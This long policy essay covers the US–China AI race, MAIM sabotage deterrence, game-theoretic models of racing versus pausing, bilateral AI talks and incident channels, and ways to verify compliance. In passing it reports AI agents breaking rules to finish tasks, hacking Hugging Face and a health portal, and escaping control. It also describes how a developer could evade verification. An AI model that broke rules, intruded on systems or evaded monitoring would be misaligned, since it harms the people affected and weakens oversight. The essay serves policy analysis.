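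The evidence for a feedback loop in AI is good. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. But the evidence does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. While companies keep adding money and chips, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the progress AI would have produced without them. Someone would have to hold those inputs steady and see whether progress still sped up, and no leading company has much reason to try.

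Forecasts of how much AI will speed up technological progress are also uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. A country might therefore get far ahead in software long before it could build and deploy the weapons its AI had designed, giving its rival some time to respond.

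The current gap between American and Chinese models is small. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for models with published weights. Unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller.

A small lead in AI could become a large gap in capability once research is automated. Suppose American companies are six months ahead when they automate their research, and that this makes it ten times faster. By the time Chinese companies reach the same point, the Americans have made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Their lead is still six months by the calendar, but the difference in capability has grown tenfold. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja are not persuaded by critics who point out that the two countries are only months apart (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025).

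The calculation depends on the pace of AI progress and on whether Chinese companies steal American models. If progress levels off, the Chinese companies soon catch up, but if the recursion keeps accelerating, the gap in capability grows further. Theft along the way might keep the gap from opening at all. Delaney considers theft a serious possibility because American companies protect their models poorly, but he adds that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models.

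Speed also determines whether the other side can react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, though one of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. Delaney points out that a very fast leap might take China by surprise, while a very slow one would give it time to keep up. China would have the motive and the time to interfere with a leap that took between several months and a few years.

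How much China fears a leap also depends on what its leaders believe. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This doubt makes an early strike less likely, but it could also leave China unprepared if the doubters are wrong.

A leap in AI does not automatically threaten a country's survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country would gain a decisive military advantage only if the leap was sudden and also produced capabilities that could defeat nuclear deterrence. In Luo Ji's universe, any advanced civilisation can already destroy a star system, so a neighbour's leap is lethal without any further assumption. Between the United States and China, the fear of a leap depends partly on the premise that AI could make a disarming strike possible, for which the evidence is much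 weaker.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal for dealing with this fear. It comes from Schmidt, who used to run Google; Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI; and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They argue that one state's attempt to build superintelligence threatens every other state, because that state could use it to dominate its rivals or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They conclude that rivals will try to disable the project before it is finished.

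They expect this to happen by degrees:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and gain access to their devices.
2. Saboteurs steal model weights or secretly spoil training runs.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike these sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means to do this, and that defence would be very difficult. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and one below ground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain what they would do at each stage, leave their data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence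 from an ordinary commercial service.

MAIM differs from dark forest deterrence mainly in timing. Luo Ji threatens to respond if the Trisolarans attack, and his response would also expose his own planet. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has a weapon to use, and successful sabotage might do the saboteur little harm. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call MAIM pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

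The early stages also make the threat easier to believe. Cheng Xin could only broadcast or do nothing, but a government can begin with a small cyberattack and escalate if the rival ignores it.

But a milder threat deters less. The Trisolarans stood to lose their planet, while a state caught building superintelligence may lose only the project, which it would also lose by giving it up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, make this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because it forces that state to spend money on protection and gives it a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. This claim is weaker than saying the threat will stop the race, but it is more plausible.

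### Can rivals see enough?

Arnold objects that MAIM requires each country to know how close the other is to superintelligence, which neither can judge reliably. If American spies saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, they might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and Washington might sabotage a harmless project. If they missed a new model design, Washington might fail to act in time.

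Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor. DeepSeek's developers credited R1's success partly to better algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside. Monitoring would become harder still if acceleration ever became self-sustaining in the sense *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes. AI would then improve faster without any increase in computing power, so a rival counting chips would notice nothing unusual.

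Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen laboratories at once in the United States alone. Spying is also dangerous, because a government that discovers foreign agents in its laboratories may not know whether they came to measure its progress or to steal it. Each side also has an incentive to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

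If these problems are serious enough, they produce the chain of suspicion in a form that Schelling would have recognised. One government fears that the other thinks it is close to superintelligence and will therefore attack it, so it attacks first. This can happen even if neither government is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Clear warnings and more openness about data centres should reduce the danger. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival can act on a mistake more quickly than one that has not, so MAIM could make each mistake more harmful even if it made mistakes rarer. Arnold himself wants to improve the scheme by monitoring more kinds of evidence and agreeing clear thresholds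 for action.

Other critics doubt that there can be a threshold. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. A state could expand its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a conflict.

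Hendrycks and Khoja propose their own red line, a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation with no human involvement, but they also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone can tell when a power grid has failed, whereas a company can increase its use of AI in research gradually and in private. An imprecise line is therefore riskier for AI research, because rivals may not be able to tell whether anything has happened.

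### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason than China to resort to sabotage.

| Claim | His probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research. | Nuclear weapons might still protect China. |
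| If so, it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. | About 60% | It would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty. | It might fear escalation or expect to catch up. |
| If it did, the United States would back down and not risk a world war. | About 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. | Washington might think that China was bluffing. |

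Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will hold back AI in the way MAIM predicts. The three figures are personal judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. Even the higher result would make MAIM less likely than not, so Delaney's estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM is already the default.

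One doubt behind the second figure is that governments may lack the foresight or the will to act. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered this doubt, saying that intelligence agencies and military hackers prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect spying and minor sabotage, but it is less convincing for physical attacks, which would need a political leader to risk a war.

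Delaney separates the question of whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. Someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long delay may accept some risk of war to get that delay, while someone who fears nuclear winter more will want to avoid sabotage altogether. In either case, he recommends research on ways to check compliance with a slowdown, because without them each side would be tempted to break out of it first.

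### Is the prize worth racing for?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, but argue that these assumptions count against racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. If the project survived, the Americans might lose control of a system that could defeat the world's armed forces. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

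Secrecy would not solve the first problem. If China could spy on the project, it might steal enough to keep pace, and the United States would gain little from racing. If China could not, it would have more reason to attack.

They conclude that states face what they call a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Restraint looks easy here mainly because they value racing alone at a fifth of mutual restraint, which is the number that people who favour racing would dispute most.

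Another of their examples shows how a rational state might race anyway. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of the superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that cut the 20 per cent chance to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared only about their own country.

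In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint published in May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control must seem before a state would pause out of self-interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure based on expert surveys. They also assume that pausing to make the technology safe removes this risk but makes winning less likely. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0.

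For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will do whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. This applies to a government that regards losing control as ten times as bad as victory is good. With twice as much uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to bring victory.

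These results change if one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It would then pause if the other did, but the state behind would join in only if C were above about 3.6. Otherwise it would use the pause to try to overtake. In this model, the small gap between American and Chinese AI therefore makes it easier for fear alone to keep both countries racing, but it also means that the prospect of a less severe catastrophe would be enough to make both willing to pause together.

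The mathematics shows that a pause can be in a state's interest, but not that it currently is. The model has only two players, each making a single choice, and assumes that both assess the danger correctly and in the same way. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British, and it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Rendall and colleagues are less encouraging about Washington, saying that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

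Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. They regard the third as potentially the worst, and say that AI systems already knowingly break rules when this helps them complete a task. Their sources include a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

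They think preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

They also question whether the race exists. China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. American sales of H200 chips would be an odd policy for a government that believed it was in a race for survival. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An anxious American official could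 easily mistake one company's ambitions for a national strategy.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods of keeping AI under control, even without a wider agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. Luo Ji's hunters have no reason to share such information, because a neighbour's accident would make them safer.

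### The suicide region

The Lowy Institute article on the "suicide region" accepts that most of these dangers are real but concludes that states will race anyway. No company would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the article argues that a government in this race is rational to ignore even a high risk of catastrophe, because every country shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize.

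This reasoning is weaker than it looks. Polluters ignore much of the harm they do because it falls on other people, but a state that causes human extinction is destroyed along with its rivals, and their deaths do not make its own loss any smaller. According to Roussel and colleagues, a government can rationally ignore the risk only if it thinks catastrophe is not much worse than defeat.

Some governments might think these conditions hold. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they believed a rival would otherwise win. The physicist Arthur Compton set a far lower limit, three in a million, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

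The article's argument is more persuasive if each government is sure that the other will race no matter what. In that case, the danger already exists, and a government that stops removes only its own contribution and gives up its chance of winning. But if the other would also stop, a government that races adds to the danger in order to win a race that its rival is willing to quit.

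## Have talks between the two governments reduced suspicion?

A government that would stop racing if its rival did needs to find out whether its rival would. Washington and Beijing can ask each other, and they have held official talks about AI since May 2024. If Luo Ji is right that humans can end a chain of suspicion by communicating, the talks should have ended this one after a link or two, but there is little sign that they have. The two governments now discuss AI more often and at a higher level than in 2024, but they have made very few promises about AI that either could catch the other breaking.

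| Date | Who met | What they agreed about AI | Did it commit anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | Nothing that they announced | No |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | People must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. | To a position, which neither can check |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. | To a meeting |
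| September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | They would set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again by November. | To another meeting, and to a channel without published rules |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | AI should stay under human control. | To a position, which the two governments describe differently |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva the following May but issued no joint statement. The US said its delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China said its delegation protested against American restrictions on China's technology industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans sent technology specialists, while a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side,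 which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

Neither side can have learned much from complaints the other had already made in public. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office, so the Geneva meeting is poor evidence of what regular talks might achieve.

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death). This was easy to agree on, since neither country was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. Neither can inspect the other's launch procedures, so neither could tell if the other changed its mind. The statement also leaves open how far AI may inform the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's report of incoming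 missiles is formally in control, but may have little other information.

The statement still has some value, because an official in either country who wanted to automate a launch would have to argue against a position their own leader had announced.

### Two accounts of September

The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing began four months later, during trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the first session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations that China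 had stolen AI technology.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government made its own announcement. According to *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the two countries are establishing a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the same arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry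 continued to use the term "AI".

The difference in wording could be trivial, because Trump uses the two terms as synonyms. But most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet, so a rule about "superintelligence incidents" could be read as covering nothing, or as covering everything from a chatbot upwards. Either Beijing dropped the term at once or the White House misreported a conversation between the two presidents. Either would be a problem for an arrangement that depends on accurate messages.

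The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked it to a system of global governance centred on the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed any global regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (Trump at APEC Summit Opposes Global Regulation of AI). He conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The two positions overlap on roughly what the governments have agreed to discuss, which is accidents and misuse that would hurt both.

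### What an incident channel could do

The two governments need a channel for discussing AI incidents. OpenAI's agents have broken into the AI company Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, into one of its health data portals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

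A message alone would not settle whether an attack was deliberate, since a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same apology. But the timing and content of a message can make it more believable. Suppose Washington warns Beijing of an escaped AI agent before Beijing has noticed it, and names the model, the method and the networks it has entered. A deliberate attacker would be unlikely to send this warning, because it would let the target stop the attack. The channel would therefore be most useful for early, specific warnings, which also reveal the most about the sender's technology and mistakes.

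VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes the work that remains. The consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

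Chinese commentators raise similar points. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What Will the November US–China AI Dialogue Discuss?), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report. Setting those consequences would do the most to commit both governments to using the channel. As of mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

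A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Beijing has often withheld such contacts when relations are bad, which is when an incident would be most dangerous. This is a good reason to make a habit of talking before the first crisis, as Kelly and colleagues recommend. Officials who already exchange routine messages every month would at least know whom to call, and they could learn something if the other side stopped replying.

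### Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems.

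Even Bessent's version rules out little, because a human would count as involved whether a commander approved every strike or approved a whole operation and let an AI choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and so is vaguer.

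The two governments had separately promised talks between officials in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (US–China AI Dialogue Gets Under Way) reports that they confirmed the date as 27 November and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. There seems to be no public report of the meeting or its results, so it is unclear whether it took place.

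Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan says the talks were possible because Trump is confident that America is ahead and so feels free to allow them. If both are right, American interest in talking could fade as the gap closes, just when the Chinese begin to feel like equals.

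### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials have been discussing these problems for much longer than governments have. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held fourteen rounds of Track II talks on AI since October 2019. Because the participants do not speak for their governments, they can discuss questions on which officials would have to defend a position. The talks have continued through several changes in relations between the two governments and have produced, among other things, glossaries of AI terms that the two sides discussed.

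Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*ānquán*), for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who calls for AI *ānquán* may mean that AI systems should not cause accidents, that hackers should not be able to break into them, or that they should not threaten the political order. An American who hears only the first meaning may think the two governments agree, and then feel deceived when China acts on the third.

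Definitions also make it clearer when a government has broken a promise. If both governments agree that an "incident" includes any AI agent that enters the other's government networks without permission, a government that stays silent after such an intrusion has broken its word. Without the definition, it can say that the intrusion was not an incident. Yuyuan Tantian puts definitions first on its list for this reason. It argues that the two countries cannot coordinate if they mean different things by "major risk". The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

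But a glossary cannot show whether an intrusion happened, who was responsible, or whether a government intends to keep its promise. Shared definitions have not led the two governments to agree on what to do about nuclear weapons. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of key nuclear terms, a project China led. China's arsenal has since more than doubled, and in 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

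Sometimes a shared vocabulary only makes a disagreement clearer. Qi Haotian argued that governments differ over how dangerous a given use of AI is. Two negotiators who learn exactly what the other means by "loss of control" may find that one thinks it likely and the other thinks it is science fiction. Knowing this still helps, because each might otherwise mistake the other's lack of interest for bad faith.

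### The argument about slowing down

Official talks in September focused on accidents and misuse. Suspicion is probably greatest over the pace of development, which the two countries debated in public, mostly through people who were not negotiators. Amodei called for AI companies to pace their work while democracies kept their lead. China's Foreign Ministry objected to "narratives of threat". American politicians cited China as a reason not to slow down.

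Each of these positions made the next one easier to defend. After Chinese officials rejected a plan that depended on China staying behind, Americans who opposed any slowdown could treat the rejection as proof that China would race whatever the United States did. Bessent made a related argument in November, saying American laboratories must preserve their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

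The American conclusion does not follow. China rejected a slowdown that would have kept it in second place, which is very weak evidence of how it would respond to one on equal terms. Nobody in this exchange seems to have offered equal terms, and Amodei could not have, since he runs a company and cannot speak for Washington. Beijing had no particular reason to treat his essay as an American negotiating position, though it may distinguish less readily than Americans do between a government and its leading companies.

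This is closer to a real chain of suspicion than most of what commentators call one. At each step, one side interpreted the other's conduct as unfavourably as the evidence allowed, and its response gave the other side more evidence for suspicion. An official dialogue was under way that month, and US officials could have used it to ask Beijing what terms it would accept, but nothing in either government's account suggests that they did.

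### Does either government mean what it says about safety?

Some Western sceptics think Chinese statements about AI safety are for show. They believe Beijing talks about risk to look responsible, win support among developing countries and encourage restraint in American companies, while its own companies race. China's rejection of calls to slow down is consistent with this view, as is its preference for the United Nations, where discussion is slow and China has many friends.

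Chinese scientists' warnings are harder for the sceptics to dismiss. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and gave a similar warning to the UN Security Council that July. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has advised the government on AI governance, joined the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, in writing a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks. Many Western researchers think such claims are exaggerated, and it would be odd to endorse them merely to make China look good. However, neither Zeng nor Xue makes policy. Their warnings show that some influential people in China worry about extreme risks, but not how far the leadership shares that worry.

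The rules a government imposes on its own companies are better evidence of its intentions than what it says in talks. Since 2023 China has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their models, which takes time and money. But much of the testing concerns political content, which the Communist Party would want to control even if it had no concerns about superintelligence. The rules prove that Beijing is willing to slow its companies down for some form of *ānquán* (safety or security), but not that it would do so to prevent a loss of control over AI.

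A Chinese sceptic could apply the same test to Washington and reach a similar conclusion. Bessent talks about keeping "human judgment firmly in command" and exchanging methods for testing models before release, while Trump promises to block anything that might restrain the technology. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?), suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be useful partly because answering the question honestly would require each government to restrict its own companies.

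### Promises about trade

The two governments' firmest commitments in 2026 concern trade in goods. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September summits produced a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. Each side can see whether the other has lowered tariffs or shipped minerals, and can retaliate quickly if it has not.

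AI has now strained that truce. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the Treasury helped draft the latest restrictions on China's access to AI hardware. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures.

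China did not carry them out at once. On 24 November, it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. This is the best evidence that contact has done some good. Beijing saw a divided administration and a president it could talk to, whereas a government that knew nothing of American politics might have taken the rule as a settled decision to cripple it.

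There are other explanations. Xi wants stability before a party congress in 2027, and China may be waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule before choosing a response. Zhou said China could still act and had many options. If the truce breaks down in January, Bessent and He will be responsible for the AI dialogue while on opposite sides of a trade war.

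## What can verification settle that talk cannot?

Importers find out at the port what tariffs Beijing charges, so the trade truce does not depend on Washington believing what Beijing says about them. An agreement on AI would be more likely to survive a trade war if each government could check the other's conduct as easily. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers what governments could check today and what they might be able to check after some years of work.

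### Conduct and intentions

Verification can check what a state does, but the chain of suspicion is about what it intends. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements about beliefs or intentions because other states cannobserve either. Even after ten years of clean inspections, Beijing would not know whether Washington was peaceful or complied only because inspectors were watching.

Beijing would often not need to know Washington's intentions if it could detect hostile preparations early. Luo Ji's hunters have to guess at intentions because the first sign of hostility may be the strike that destroys them. If a neighbour had to prepare for months in plain view, a hunter could wait and see. It would matter less whether the neighbour was benign, or thought the hunter was, because the hunter would see the preparations whether the motive was malice or fear. This is why, in the assurance game, early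 detection lowers the confidence a government needs before it holds back.

Verification must also detect a violation early enough for the other government to respond. Suppose that a forbidden training run takes four months and that the other government needs two months to respond, perhaps by restarting its own programme. An alarm after one month leaves a month to spare. An alarm after three months is too late, because the developer will have finished the model before the response is ready and can copy it anywhere. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that detection at that stage provides information but not a warning.

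Verification also helps a state prove that it is keeping its word. In Liu's universe, a benign civilisation can prove that it is benign only by something as drastic as slowing the light around its own star. A government can instead admit inspectors and expel them if the agreement fails, so the offer is easier to make but also less reassuring.

Verification does not help if one side would rather race. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, stresses that it cannot create a common interest in restraint. He therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China may both continue to develop AI but must declare large training runs in advance. This could suit both if each fears a surprise and neither expects a short lead to last. A leader that expects a permanent monopoly has no reason to join, because warning its rival would only weaken its position.

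### What each method can detect

Most proposals start with chips. AI also needs data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, house and power.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power a country has, and roughly where | Smuggled chips, powerful consumer chips, and what anyone does with the rest | Governments could start now, with incomplete records |
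| Satellites and power use | Large data centres and their growth | The work inside them, and small scattered sites | Available now, without the other side's consent |
| Inspections | Whether a site's equipment matches its declaration | Sites that nobody has declared or found | Quick to organise once governments agree, which they have not |
| Records of training runs | The size and timing of declared runs | Runs on hardware outside the scheme | Developers can keep logs now, but a rival has little reason to trust them |
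| Hardware that reports its own use | Whether particular computations followed the rules | Anything on hardware without the feature | Partly available, but not tested against a hostile state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever staff do not know or dare not report | Quick to set up, but unreliable alone |

A chip count could begin with factory and sales records, since few companies make the most advanced chips. A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The count will still miss some chips. Washington alleges that Moonshot acquired chips that American rules should have kept from it. If that is true, an official total for China would have been wrong. Harack and colleagues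 add that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to cover them or limit what they can do.

Satellites can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Electricity use limits the number of chips that can be running. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 67,000 of them. But the power drawn may look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

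Inspectors could enter data centres, count the machines and see how the chips are connected, which affects whether they can train one large model together. Daley would combine such visits with records that laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep in a form that shows any tampering. A joint US–Chinese secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for limited access where the figures did not match. A developer could still try to avoid detection by splitting a training run among several companies or countries, so that no single record crossed the threshold.

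Whistleblowers might reveal things that machines cannot detect, such as a manager's order to falsify records. But both countries punish people who pass secrets to foreigners, so a treaty would have to make it legal to report violations to the secretariat, and even then few employees might take the risk. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up schemes that rely on staff fairly quickly, but that an agreement should not depend on them alone.

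### How hardware could report its own use

The most ambitious methods would let a developer prove that it followed the rules without revealing its model. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. As the developer's computers run, trusted hardware turns the data, code and model into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment does not disclose the material, but the developer cannot later substitute different material without the string failing to match.
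2. The developer gives these strings to the other government.
3. It later sends the material itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the material matches the strings.
5. It tests whether the computations obeyed the rules and releases only the result. The other government can add secret tests of its own, so that the developer cannot prepare for them.

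The commitments could come from the AI chips or from separate devices on the network. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip works on them and can prove which program ran, but adding new functions to chips would take several years. The two governments would also struggle to show that such a chip had no hidden purpose, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. An American inspector would have to trust a Huawei processor, and a Chinese inspector would have to trust one from Nvidia.

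Separate network devices avoid some of this difficulty because they can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries might manufacture together or test independently. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build these devices after as little as several months of concentrated work, though using them at scale would need more research. Both versions still require inspectors to check the equipment and monitor it continuously, because a developer could otherwise route traffic around the device. Neither version detects a hidden data centre, so the scheme also needs satellites, chip counts and intelligence.

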